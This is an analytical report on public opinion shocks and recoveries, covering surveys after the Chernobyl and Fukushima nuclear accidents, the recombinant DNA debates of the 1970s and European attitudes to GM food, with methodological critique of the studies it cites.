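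The share who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 points, from a base of about 28%. The question did not mention nuclear power, so it measures wider environmental worry, not opposition to reactors. The rise passed the main checks. Concern did not jump on the same dates in 2010 or 2012, and worries about crime, health, jobs and the economy did not jump either. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones gave almost the same estimate as comparing the two groups.

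The increase began to shrink after about six weeks, and concern fell by a further 8 to 9 points after 30 May, when the government announced that it would close all of Germany's nuclear plants. Goebel and colleagues found no significant effect in 2012.

They credit the closure plan with much of the fall, but this explanation is much less secure than their estimate of the initial rise. Their main evidence is that concern lasted longer after Chernobyl, when there was no such plan. Concern, measured by the same survey question, rose by 10 to 12 points in 1986 and was still 4 to 10 points higher in each of the next three years, although other environmental news could have helped keep it high. They also found that concern in Switzerland stayed high through the end of 2011, but Switzerland was phasing out nuclear power too, which weakens the comparison. German concern had also started falling before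 the closure plan was announced.

The Chernobyl result also illustrates the problem of late respondents. *The Chernobyl Disaster, Concern about the Environment, and Life Satisfaction* (Berger, 2010) had already found a sharp rise in concern using the same panel. But it used only the 1986 interviews, about 80% of which took place before the accident, and the people interviewed afterwards might already have differed from the rest. Goebel and colleagues added other years to subtract any lasting difference between early and late respondents, and they still found the rise.

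### How far apart the surveys can be

A panel survey that interviewed Germans only in early 2010 and early 2012 would have found no effect of Fukushima. Researchers could see the rise because they had the exact dates of interviews within 2011.

Survey waves three years apart are even worse for measuring an event's effect. Suppose an event raises concern by 12 points and the effect then halves every six months. It would be 6 points after six months, 3 points after a year and 0.2 points after three years. Surveys of 1,000 people would probably detect the 6-point effect, usually miss the 3-point effect and almost certainly miss the 0.2-point effect, which would take more than a million respondents per wave to detect. If the two waves show the same level of concern, the public may never have reacted, or it may have reacted strongly and calmed down. If they differ, the cause could be a lasting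 jump after the event, continued growth in concern or some later event. The same limit applies to a two-wave Swiss study of attitudes to AI.

To tell whether a change in opinion fades or lasts, a pollster should ask the same question within a few weeks of the event and again after about three, six and twelve months. Each poll needs enough respondents to detect the part of the change that would last.

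### Measuring the shock itself

Researchers also need to measure how much attention the event received, separately from its effect on opinion. Otherwise they can't tell whether a small change in concern means that people were unmoved or that few noticed the event.

Researchers usually measure news coverage by counting the articles that contain chosen words in a fixed set of outlets each week. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for outlets that publish more over time. The shock can then be described by its peak relative to the usual level and by how long coverage stays at or above a cut-off. If a topic normally gets 200 articles a week, reaches 1,000 after an event and drops below 400 five weeks later, the peak is five times the usual level and, with a cut-off of double that level, the shock lasts five weeks. Researchers should choose the words, outlets and cut-off before looking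 at the opinion data.

Search data take more care to interpret, partly because Google Trends does not publish the number of searches. It sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to match, so figures from separate downloads are not comparable. The choice of search terms also matters. Goebel and colleagues tracked German searches for terms such as "renewable energies", which rose sharply after Fukushima, dropped within weeks and settled above their old level. Those searches reflect interest in alternatives to nuclear power more than fear of an accident. Similarly, many people who search for "ChatGPT" just want to use it, so searches about AI's dangers or job losses would be a better sign of alarm.

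News counts can also help researchers choose which interviews to compare. Muñoz and colleagues found that the Charlie Hebdo attack dominated French news until 25 January, which is one reason they set a 20-day limit. They also suggest checking whether more people name a related issue as the country's most important problem. So few people name AI that this check would probably fail even after a large shock. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* takes a more detailed approach, linking a panel survey that began soon after ChatGPT's release to an analysis of news articles about ChatGPT. Researchers can use such data to test whether people who saw more of the coverage changed their views more.

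Attention and concern do not always fade together. Goebel and colleagues counted mentions of Chernobyl and Fukushima in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a leading German newspaper, and found that coverage rose and fell in almost exactly the same way after both accidents. Yet environmental concern stayed high for years after Chernobyl and for only a few months after Fukushima. If opinion depended only on the volume of news, as Mazur's hypothesis implies, concern should have lasted about as long after both accidents.

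## Nuclear accidents: sharp falls in support and unequal recoveries

Researchers need polls from many countries and more than one accident to find out whether differences like the one between Germany's reactions to Chernobyl and Fukushima follow a pattern. Nuclear power is one of the few technologies with both. Bauer and colleagues used published polls that their lead author had collected over 25 years. The collection covers 60 countries from 1977 to 2016, but has only 426 of a possible 2,340 yearly readings.

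### Three accidents on one scale

The pollsters had asked different questions, so Bauer and colleagues converted each result into an acceptance score:

acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

A score of 0.5 means that equal shares of people favour and oppose nuclear power. If 50% favour it, 35% oppose it and 15% don't know, the score is 50 ÷ 85, or 0.59. The table shows the median change from the year before each accident to the year after. The last column assumes that 15% of people have no opinion, which is about the average in these polls.

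| Accident | Countries with polls | Median fall in acceptance | Equivalent fall in the share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 11 | 0.109 | 9 points |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 | 0.333 | 28 points |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 32 | 0.165 | 14 points |

These falls are far larger than ordinary changes. In the two years before Fukushima, the average score across countries changed by 0.005 or less a year. More severe accidents were also followed by larger falls, although each median covers a different set of countries, and the one for Three Mile Island covers only 11 countries.

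Bauer and colleagues' choice of polls adds some error. When a country had several polls in one year, they kept the one most favourable to nuclear power, which they acknowledge may overstate support. This may also understate the falls, because pollsters tend to ask about nuclear power more often after an accident, and the highest of five results will usually be higher than the highest of two. But the data can overstate a fall if a country's only poll one year asked about nuclear energy in general and its only poll the next year asked about building new plants, which fewer people support.

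Bauer and colleagues also estimated the Fukushima effect with a regression on 159 yearly readings from 23 countries between 1999 and 2012, and found a much smaller effect. Acceptance was 0.091 lower after the accident, after allowing for national income, press freedom, reliance on nuclear power and other differences. When they looked only at changes within each country, the fall was 0.102, nearly a fifth of the starting score of about 0.52. They call this a drop of roughly 10%, which is its share of the full 0-to-1 scale.

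The paper doesn't explain why the regression gives a fall of about 0.09 when the median fall was 0.165. The figures probably differ mainly because they use different baselines. The median compares one year with the next, while the regression compares the years after the accident with the average of all the years before it. Suppose a country's acceptance averaged 0.45 from 1999 to 2010 but had climbed to 0.50 by 2010, then dropped to 0.34 in 2011 and recovered to 0.38 in 2012. The year-on-year fall is 0.16, but the averages before and after the accident differ by only 0.09. The two figures also cover different sets of countries, and one is a median while the other is an average. The year-on-year figure is the better guide for a forecast that starts from the latest poll.

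### Physical facts or national history

The falls in support varied greatly between countries, and Bauer and colleagues tested two explanations. The first comes from a 2013 study by Kim, Kim and Kim, who related changes of opinion after Fukushima to physical and institutional facts about each country. They concluded that opinion had turned more sharply against nuclear power in countries that were further from the accident, had more reactors for their size, had run them for longer or had heavily censored media, and less sharply in countries that got a large share of their electricity from nuclear power.

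Their data came from a WIN-Gallup poll of 24,556 people in 42 countries, conducted within about a month of the accident. Interviewers asked people for their current view of nuclear energy and then for the view they had held before the earthquake. Bauer and colleagues, who had polls from before and after the accident, found that people overestimated how far their views had shifted. They give no table of the differences, so the size of the overestimate is unclear. It affects explanations of the shift as well as its measured size, because a factor that seems to predict a change of opinion may instead predict how people remember their old opinion.

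Bauer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with polls taken before and after the accident in 28 countries. They left out Japan because they considered experiencing a national disaster different from hearing about one abroad. Distance from the accident then had no statistically significant effect, though it did when they put Japan back in. Support fell less in countries with more press censorship, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues had reported.

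Having at least one reactor reduced the fall in support by an estimated 62 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but a longer history of running reactors increased it. For a country with 30 years of experience, the second effect is about 54 points, so the fall is only about 8 points smaller than in a country without reactors.

The basic version of Bauer and colleagues' physical model accounts for about 43% of the variation between countries, even after the usual adjustment for the number of variables, so their conclusion that the model explains little is too harsh. But with nine variables and 28 countries, some of that 43% could be chance. Physical facts probably matter most where people face some exposure. After Chernobyl, changes in European opinion followed the dose of radioactive fallout, and attitudes changed more among Swedish farmers, pregnant women and people living in affected areas.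 But in Lithuania, where nobody was at risk from Fukushima, supporters went from leading opponents by 19 points to trailing them by 80.

Bauer and colleagues prefer the alternative explanation, that a country responds to a distant accident according to its "cultural memory" of nuclear power. They measured this memory in three ways: how far acceptance had fallen after Chernobyl, how fast it had risen or fallen between 1996 and 2010, and its average level over those years. The fall after Chernobyl was by far the best predictor of the fall after Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

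The correlation is high for two accidents 25 years apart, but it rests on only 11 countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. With so few, the 95% range runs from about 0.48 to 0.96. Italy had the largest fall both times (57 points, then 51), and one extreme case can raise a correlation considerably, but the pattern also appears among the other ten countries. Denmark, France, Germany and the United States lost an average of about 32 points after Chernobyl and 22 after Fukushima. The other six lost an average of about 15 points after Chernobyl, and three of them (Belgium, Finland and Ireland) lost fewer than 9 after Fukushima.

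The evidence for the other two measures of memory is weak. Across 31 countries, those where support had been rising before 2011 had slightly smaller falls after Fukushima (a correlation of 0.21). In the 23 countries with the best data, Bauer and colleagues report that those with rising support had larger falls (a correlation of −0.73), and suggest that people with higher hopes were more disappointed. But this result and their grouping of the same 23 countries can't both be right as they describe them. The group with the largest falls, averaging 42 points, was Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, where support had on average been declining.

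Their significance tests are doubtful too. They report a correlation of 0.069 across 11 countries as significant at the 1% level, probably because the calculation treated repeated readings from the same country as separate cases. If each country counts once, a correlation among 11 has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant even at the 5% level. The 0.84 exceeds that threshold, but several of the weaker results don't.

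Comparisons between countries are complicated by the fact that support can fall further where it starts higher. Acceptance in the four eastern European countries averaged 0.67 before the accident and fell by 42 points. In Greece it started at 0.14, so it could fall by at most 14 points, and it fell by 11.5. Greece therefore lost a larger share of its earlier support, about 83% compared with 63% in the other four. A country with high support before both accidents could also fall a long way twice, which would produce some correlation between the falls even if memory of the first accident had no effect. Bauer and colleagues tried to remove this effect by controlling for the level of acceptance, and the correlation stayed at 0.84, but 11 countries are too few to separate six influences reliably.

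Even a solid correlation would not show that memory was the cause. A country with strong environmental groups and a critical press in 1986 may well have had both in 2011, and would then have reacted strongly to each accident even if nobody remembered the first. The results for Three Mile Island fit the memory account poorly. Responses to it were almost unrelated to responses to Chernobyl (a correlation of 0.08), although the two accidents were only seven years apart. Bauer and colleagues say that the memory of Three Mile Island had faded, but they would have to explain why one memory faded within seven years and another lasted for 25. Whatever the cause, forecasters can still sensibly use a country's reaction to the last major accident as a first guess at its reaction to the next.

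### Recoveries outside Japan

Opposition across Europe rose after Chernobyl and then moved back towards its long-term trend, according to a 1989 review by Verplanken that Bauer and colleagues summarise. Supporters of nuclear power held more ambivalent and less stable views than opponents. Acceptance across all the countries in the database recovered from the late 1980s into the 2000s, helped by the argument that nuclear power could limit climate change, and fell again after 2011.

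In Britain, opinion after Fukushima hardly seemed to need a recovery. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*, compared surveys from 2005, early 2010 and August 2011. About a third of people had a favourable view of nuclear power in all three. Several other answers became more positive:

| Great Britain | 2005 | 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
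| Very or fairly concerned about nuclear power | 59% | 54% | 47% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 41% | 36% | 28% |
| Wants more nuclear power stations | 9% | 17% | 23% |

Part of the last change may come from the change in survey method. The first two surveys used face-to-face interviews and the third was online, where about twice as many people chose "don't know" or "none of these" on the question about risks and benefits. When those people are excluded, the share who saw more risk than benefit still fell from 40% to 33%. The timing is a bigger problem, because the third survey took place more than five months after the accident and opinion may have dipped and recovered in between. Poortinga and colleagues refer to a "rebound" in British support.

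They had expected a major accident to revive hidden worries, and they offer only tentative reasons why it didn't. People may have thought that an earthquake and tsunami could not cause the same accident in Britain, or been reassured by the lack of radiation deaths. Research after Chernobyl had similarly found that people's attitudes depended on whether they blamed that reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general.

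Chinese opinion fell after Fukushima and recovered unevenly. *The changing risk Perception towards nuclear power in China* (Huang, Ruoying and colleagues, 2018) compared three surveys of the same area, the last taken three years after the accident. By then acceptance, trust and views of risk and benefit had each moved part of the way back, and the groups whose acceptance had fallen most had regained most. People were no less tolerant of minor anomalies at nuclear plants, but their tolerance of more serious incidents had dropped substantially since the second survey. A poll of general support alone would have suggested that the shock was wearing off and missed this drop in tolerance.

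South Korean support for nuclear power is now very high. In April 2025, 87% of people said it was necessary and 75% considered the plants safe, both records for that survey, according to Asia Economy's *Korea Energy Information & Culture Agency National Perception Survey Results*. In government polls from January 2026, nearly eight in ten people called it necessary, as 정 reported in *Public backs nuclear power, new plants likely*. People can think nuclear power is necessary and still dislike it, so these figures are not comparable with the acceptance scores.

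### Japan: opposition grew after the first weeks

In Japan, opposition to nuclear power kept growing after the first polls that followed the accident. In spring 2011, 44% of people wanted the country to use less nuclear power and 46% wanted to keep the existing level. A year later, 70% wanted less and 25% wanted no change, according to the Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012). A forecaster who assumed that opposition had peaked in the first weeks would have predicted a decline, but it rose by 26 points.

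Anger at the authorities is a more plausible cause of the increase than fear. Over the same year, disapproval of the government's handling of the plant rose from 69% to 80%, while the share of people worried that they or their family had been exposed to radiation fell from 59% to 52%. The country had also kept running as its reactors closed one after another, which may have made nuclear power look less essential.

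Pew had no survey from before the accident, but Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura's *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* reports yearly results from before and after it for 500 adults living within 30 kilometres of Tokyo Station. Support for using nuclear power fell from 43.8% in January 2011, two months before the accident, to 20.6% in January 2012. It was 23.2% a year later, so the retained share of the initial fall was 89%. Anxiety about nuclear power rose from 49.8% to 70.8% and then to 73.8% over the same period. Nearly two years after the accident, there was almost no sign of either change fading.

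The same survey also covers a smaller shock, a leak of radioactive water caused by an earthquake at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in July 2007. Support was 43.2% two months before the leak and 41.8% in December 2008, a difference well within sampling error. Support may have fallen in between, but any fall did not last.

Worry about food took even longer to ease. *Attitudes toward possible food radiation contamination following the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Kusumi, Miura and colleagues, 2023) reports ten surveys of married people in three regions, conducted from six months to nine years after the accident. Average anxiety about contamination fell from 3.63 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. The share who refused food from contaminated areas even when it met the safety standard fell from 35% to 19%. Neither anxiety nor avoidance declined in the first three years, so the change would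 have looked permanent in a three-year study.

Many of the people who stopped refusing such food became neutral rather than willing to eat it. Refusal fell by 16 percentage points, while the neutral group grew by 9 and the willing group by 6. Conversation about the disaster declined much more than worry did. In the Tokyo area, the share of people who never discussed the disaster or radiation with their partner rose from 17% to 67%.

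Only 423 of the panel's original 1,752 members answered the tenth survey, although Kusumi and colleagues found that those who left had started with similar levels of anxiety and avoidance to those who stayed. There was no survey before the accident, so nobody can calculate a retained share. Every survey after the first took place around the March anniversary, when television programmes about the disaster may have revived people's worries. If so, the true decline was larger than the measured one.

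### Japan's recovery up to 2026

The Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), a foundation that works with electricity companies to inform the public about nuclear power, has surveyed 1,200 people nearly every year since 2007. Since 2014 it has asked what Japan should do with nuclear power. The table uses figures from a presentation of the survey, *原子力に関する世論調査* ("Opinion poll on nuclear power") (永田 [Nagata], 2026).

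| Preferred policy | 2014 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase, or keep at the level before the accident | 10.1% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Use for now but abolish gradually | 47.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 44.0% | 39.8% |
| Abolish at once | 16.2% | 14.9% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Don't know | 20.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 33.1% |

Outright opposition has fallen sharply, but between 2014 and 2024 the "don't know" group grew by 12.5 points, more than the 8.2-point growth in the most supportive group. In JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査 (2024年度)* (2025), the most common reason undecided people gave, cited by 33.5%, was that they didn't know which information to believe.

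JAERO's headline was that a majority, 58.1%, accepted the use of nuclear power for the time being. That total includes everyone who wants to abolish it gradually. The same total was 57.9% in 2014, so this measure barely changed in ten years. But distrust has gradually fallen back to about its level before the accident. In 2024, 13.2% of people associated nuclear power with "cannot be trusted", although 55.4% still associated it with "dangerous".

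Support for restarting the closed reactors, by contrast, stayed at about 30% in the Asahi newspaper's yearly polls from 2013 until it rose to 38% in 2022 and 51% in February 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. The surge in energy prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause than slow forgetting, which would not produce eight flat years and then a rise of about 20 points in two. In the 2023 poll, 81% of people said that rising energy costs had become a greater burden. JAIF, a nuclear industry association, reported that JAERO's 2022 survey had also found a jump of 18.3 points in the share who picked electricity prices as an issue.

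The passage of time and a new reason to want the electricity both seem to have changed opinion. The share who wanted to abolish nuclear power at once had halved by 2021, before the invasion, so the strongest opposition faded with time. But weaker opposition turned into support for restarts only when people had that new reason. Support for restarts stayed flat from 2013 to 2021, so a forecast of no change would have been right every year until the invasion, an unrelated shock, and badly wrong after it.

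The level of support still depends on the question. In a March 2022 poll by the Nikkei newspaper, 53% backed restarts if the reactors could be made safe (Free Malaysia Today, *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima*, 2022), compared with 38% in Asahi's poll that year. New plants had less support than restarts. In August 2022, 34% favoured building or expanding plants and 58% opposed it (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*).

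Since then support for restarts has levelled off. Jiji Press found 48.4% in favour and 27.9% against in July 2022, and 44.7% in favour and 26.1% against in December 2025 (*Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants*, 2025). The acceptance score was 0.63 in both polls, because the only real change was a larger undecided group. Asahi again found 51% in favour in February 2026, with opposition down to 35% (NAMPA, *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants*, 2026).

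## Recombinant DNA and GM food: related techniques, different outcomes

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The technique later led to both insulin made by bacteria and genetically modified (GM) crops. Americans argued fiercely about the laboratory research in 1976, but most supported it ten years later. Europeans turned against GM food in the late 1990s, and most still opposed it in 2010. Neither controversy began with an accident like those at nuclear plants.

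### From Asilomar to the Cambridge city council

The first warnings about recombinant DNA came from scientists. In 1973, participants in a conference on nucleic acids wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the new experiments. Biologists were especially concerned about DNA from viruses that cause cancer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. They had no evidence of harm, but they thought bacteria carrying new combinations of genes might spread widely.

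Scientists, lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that by then most of the scientists were asking how the research should proceed rather than whether it should. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked experiments by hazard and matched them to four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4. They also relied on strains of bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to humans.

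The dispute reached the wider public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long built his political career on fighting Harvard. After a local newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", he called hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, which drew overflow audiences, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council then halted all recombinant DNA work in the city. Scheffler says the halt was for three months and *A Controversy On Tape* says six, perhaps because the council extended it. A board of nine residents questioned experts for five months, and its January 1977 report called for stricter safeguards than the NIH's.

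Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research. Singer's *Recombinant DNA Research and NIH* describes how the NIH revised its guidelines in January 1979 and added a procedure for changing them continually. The NIH relaxed most of the guidelines a year later. Local regulation spread, however, as dozens of towns around Boston copied Cambridge, and by 2024 ninety had their own regulations. Local alarm could also return, as it did in 1982, when a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. The company's president took water samples from the sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials.

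### Too few polls to show a trajectory

Time's *Doomsday* quoted headlines of the period such as "Science that frightens scientists". Headlines and crowded hearings are evidence that the issue was salient, at least in university towns, but they don't measure national public opinion.

The national surveys of the 1970s are little help in tracking opinion on recombinant DNA because they asked about science in general. In 1972, about 70% of Americans told the National Science Board's pollsters that science had made the world better, and the results were similar in 1974 and 1976. Asilomar evidently did not reduce people's faith in science, but someone could have that faith and still want to ban recombinant DNA experiments. Without a repeated question about the experiments, there is no way to tell whether concern rose and faded or hardly rose outside a few cities.

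Much better evidence comes from a survey of 1,273 adults in October and November 1986, reported in the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). The office, which advised Congress on science, commissioned it from the pollster Louis Harris. The report's last chapter, *The Future of Biotechnology*, gives these results:

| Opinion of genetic engineering, United States, 1986 | Share of adults |
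|---|---|
| Research should continue | 82% |
| Research should stop | 13% |
| Potential danger is so great that strict regulations are necessary | 77% |
| Risks have been greatly exaggerated | 55% |
| Better if we did not know how to alter cells genetically | 33% |

The public supported the research but was also considerably worried. Fifty-two percent of adults thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment, but 66% expected genetic engineering to make life better for everyone. Even among people who thought it would be better not to know how to alter cells, 63% wanted research to continue.

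There was no sign of a party divide either, since 80% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted research to continue. Another survey question was about tests in people's own communities of bacteria that protect strawberries from frost. The summary puts support at 63%, but the chapter's table gives 53% (14% strongly and 39% somewhat in favour). The lower figure must be right, because 14% didn't care and 32% were opposed.

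Many of these opinions were probably not firmly held. Only 19% of people had heard about any potential danger from genetically engineered products. Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* reported another early poll, in which 39% of Americans had never heard of genetic engineering.

Opinion could have followed several paths to the level measured by a single survey ten years after the Cambridge hearings. The closest data to a trend are again about science in general. *Mixed views of biotech* reports that 58% of Americans thought the benefits of science outweighed its risks in 1980, and 62% thought so in the 1986 survey. A difference that small could easily be sampling error.

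The Federation of American Scientists credits the scientists' voluntary restraint with earning public trust and avoiding legislation. The claim about trust is plausible, since the 1986 survey found that people thought university scientists could judge the risks better than federal agencies could. But a single survey cannot show whether the restraint earned that trust or whether people already had it. The restraint also did not prevent legislation in Cambridge.

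Scheffler thinks the local rules helped the industry because they gave companies and their investors a predictable place to build. This complicates the expectation, drawn earlier from Kasperson and colleagues, that a shock will have a higher retained share if it leaves new rules behind. New rules may calm people if they let a technology go ahead under supervision, but may confirm their fears if they ban it.

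### GM food in fifteen countries

European opinion on GM food is much better documented. In 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010, the European Commission's surveys asked whether GM food should be encouraged. This period began with several shocks. In March 1996, the British government announced a probable link between BSE ("mad cow disease") and a fatal human illness. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived that autumn. Dolly, a cloned sheep, became world news in February 1997. In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments.

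The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The European Commission reported these figures for the fifteen countries that were members throughout. The countries run from Austria, where support hardly changed overall, to Greece, where it fell furthest. The last row is an average that counts every country equally.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 | Change, 1996 to 2010 |
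|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 | +1 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 | −1 |
| Sweden | 35 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 28 | −7 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 | −8 |
| Ireland | 57 | 45 | 57 | 43 | 37 | −20 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 | −25 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | 26 | 16 | 19 | −25 |
| Portugal | 63 | 47 | 56 | 56 | 37 | −26 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 | −27 |
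| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 | −27 |
| Belgium | 57 | 40 | 39 | 28 | 28 | −29 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 | −29 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 | −31 |
| Finland | 65 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 30 | −35 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 | −39 |
| Average | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 | −22 |

The average shows a long decline with one pause, which describes many of the countries poorly. British support fell 15 points, rose 9, fell 11 and rose 9, ending only 8 points below where it started. Greek support fell 28 points in the first three years and never got back above 26%. Averaging those two countries alone gives 51, 29, 36, 25 and 27%, which looks like a sharp fall followed by rough stability, a pattern that matches neither country.

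In other countries, support hardly changed or fell late. Danish support stayed between 31% and 35% throughout. Dutch support fell by 6 points between 1996 and 1999, then by 25 points between 2002 and 2005, long after the best-known shocks. A forecaster using the Dutch figures in 2002 would reasonably have concluded that the public there was not easily alarmed.

None of these changes can be attributed to a single event. BSE had been in the news for months before the 1996 interviews, so the 1996 figures don't show opinion before that scare. The effects of later events can't be separated either, because the next survey was not until 1999. In 2005 and 2010, only half of the roughly 1,000 people interviewed in each country were asked about GM food, so a country's figure has to move by about 6 or 7 points between those surveys to stand out from sampling error. Britain's recovery of 9 points is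 larger than that, but the Dutch rise of 3 points could be sampling error.

The survey question also changed. In 1999, interviewers asked about using "modern biotechnology" to make food, for example to add protein or extend shelf life (Gaskell 2000, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*). By 2005, they asked about "genetically modified food" made from plants or micro-organisms with altered genes. If the wording changed between 2002 and 2005, the change coincided with a 10-point fall in the average.

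Wording of this kind can affect answers. Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) report in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* that 8% more people expected "biotechnology" to improve their lives than expected "genetic engineering" to. The gap was over 20 points in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Germany, but "biotechnology" had no such advantage in Spain or Italy. If wording caused the fall in support for GM food after 2002, support should have fallen furthest in the first five countries. It fell by 12 points on average there, about the same as in the eight countries outside both groups. Support hardly changed in Spain and Italy taken together, which does fit a wording effect. So the new question may account for some of the fall, but probably not most of it. Comparing 1996 with 1999, or 2005 with 2010, is safer than comparing years on either side of the wording change.

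### Who left the supporters' side

Gaskell examined the change between 1996 and 1999 using further survey questions about whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable. Most people who answered consistently fitted one of three patterns: they supported it and saw no risk, supported it despite seeing a risk, or opposed it on every count. Among these people, the "decided public", the share of opponents rose from 39% to 53%.

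Among everyone interviewed, opposition grew less than that suggests. Opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while the two groups of supporters together fell from 32% to 21%. The decided public therefore shrank from 52% to 45%, so much of the net change came from people whose answers no longer formed a clear pattern.

The remaining support was not very firm either. In 1999, 57% of those who saw no risk in GM food agreed that it was fundamentally unnatural, and 31% agreed that they dreaded the idea of it. A forecaster at the time could have taken these doubts, which the headline percentage did not show, as a warning that support might fall further. By 2005, supporters who accepted a risk had dropped from 25% to 17% of the decided public, although the later figure includes ten new member states.

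### Medicine and food in the same surveys

American views of laboratory research and European views of GM food are hard to compare because the surveys differed in country, decade and question. The European surveys allow a fairer comparison because they covered several uses of genetic engineering at the same time. The table shows the percentage of the decided public that opposed each use.

| Use of biotechnology | 1996 | 1999 |
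|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited diseases | 7% | 8% |
| Medicines and vaccines made with human genes in bacteria | 9% | 13% |
| GM crops | 21% | 34% |
| GM food | 39% | 53% |

Opposition to GM crops grew by 13 points and opposition to GM food by 14, while opposition to medical uses of genetic modification barely grew over the same years. Genetically modified bacteria made the medicines, so people were not objecting simply to the technique.

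In 2005, Europeans also tended to see gene therapy, which treats disease by intervening in a patient's genes, as risky. But 80% of the decided public supported it, including 36% who did so despite the risk. Total support for GM food was 42%.

General optimism about biotechnology, measured as the share of Europeans who expected it to improve their way of life, fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, then recovered to 52% in 2005. Gaskell and colleagues also calculated an index for each country, equal to the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists, divided by the percentage of everyone with an opinion. The British index fell from 53 in 1991 to 5 in 1999, then rose to 50 in 2005. Yet British support for GM food in 2005 was 35%, the lowest in the series.

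Gaskell and colleagues suggest that news about GM crops shaped most people's idea of biotechnology in the 1990s, and that medical research did so after 2000. If so, answers to the general question about biotechnology became more favorable again partly because people had a different use of it in mind.

### Why opposition to GM food lasted

Researchers have offered several explanations, and the surveys allow at least a rough test of each.

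The most popular explanation is that GM food offered shoppers no benefit. Gaskell argues that people accept risk only for a useful product, which fits the contrast with medicine. In 2005, 56% of Europeans said they would buy GM food if it were healthier and 51% if it contained less pesticide residue, but only 36% if it were cheaper. What people say they would buy is weak evidence, though. The explanation also accounts for why support was low better than for why it fell, because GM food had no obvious benefit for shoppers in 1996 either, when support averaged 50%. And in the 2010 survey, beliefs about safety were by far the best predictor of support for GM food, ahead of beliefs about benefits.

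Distrust of regulators better explains the timing. BSE had damaged confidence in official assurances about food, and many governments were promoting biotechnology while also regulating it. But support for GM food did not recover when trust did. Gaskell and colleagues found that trust in scientists and the biotechnology industry had improved substantially between 1999 and 2005, and *The 2010 Eurobarometer on the life sciences* (2011) describes less criticism of technology based on distrust of government and industry. Average support for GM food still fell from 39% in 1999 to 28% in 2010. Distrust may have started the opposition, but people who had decided that GM food was unsafe could go on believing it after their trust returned.

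Campaigns and supermarkets also played a part. Gaskell links the Greek collapse to an intensive national campaign that led to boycotts of GM food. In Britain, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace promised to remove GM ingredients, and larger chains followed, mainly to protect their market position. People in British focus groups took this as proof that they had been right to worry. Supermarkets were also responding to their customers, so public opinion and the supermarkets' decisions influenced each other. Campaigns and boycotts may help to explain why support fell in both countries, but they don't explain why the fall largely reversed in Britain and lasted in Greece. By 2002, British support had recovered by 9 points, while Greek support had regained only 5 of the 28 points it had lost.

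In 2010, support for GM food averaged 20% in six countries that had banned GM crops (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg) and 33% in the six that had planted them (the Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain). The European Commission's report suggests a link between private attitudes and public policies but leaves open which causes which.

Five of the six countries with bans took part in the 1996 survey, before the bans existed, and their average support was already 13 points below that of the other ten countries in the table. By 2010, the gap was 14 points. Bans therefore look more like a result of low support than a cause of it. They could still have lowered support somewhat, because the five countries lost 56% of their original support, compared with 40% in the other ten.

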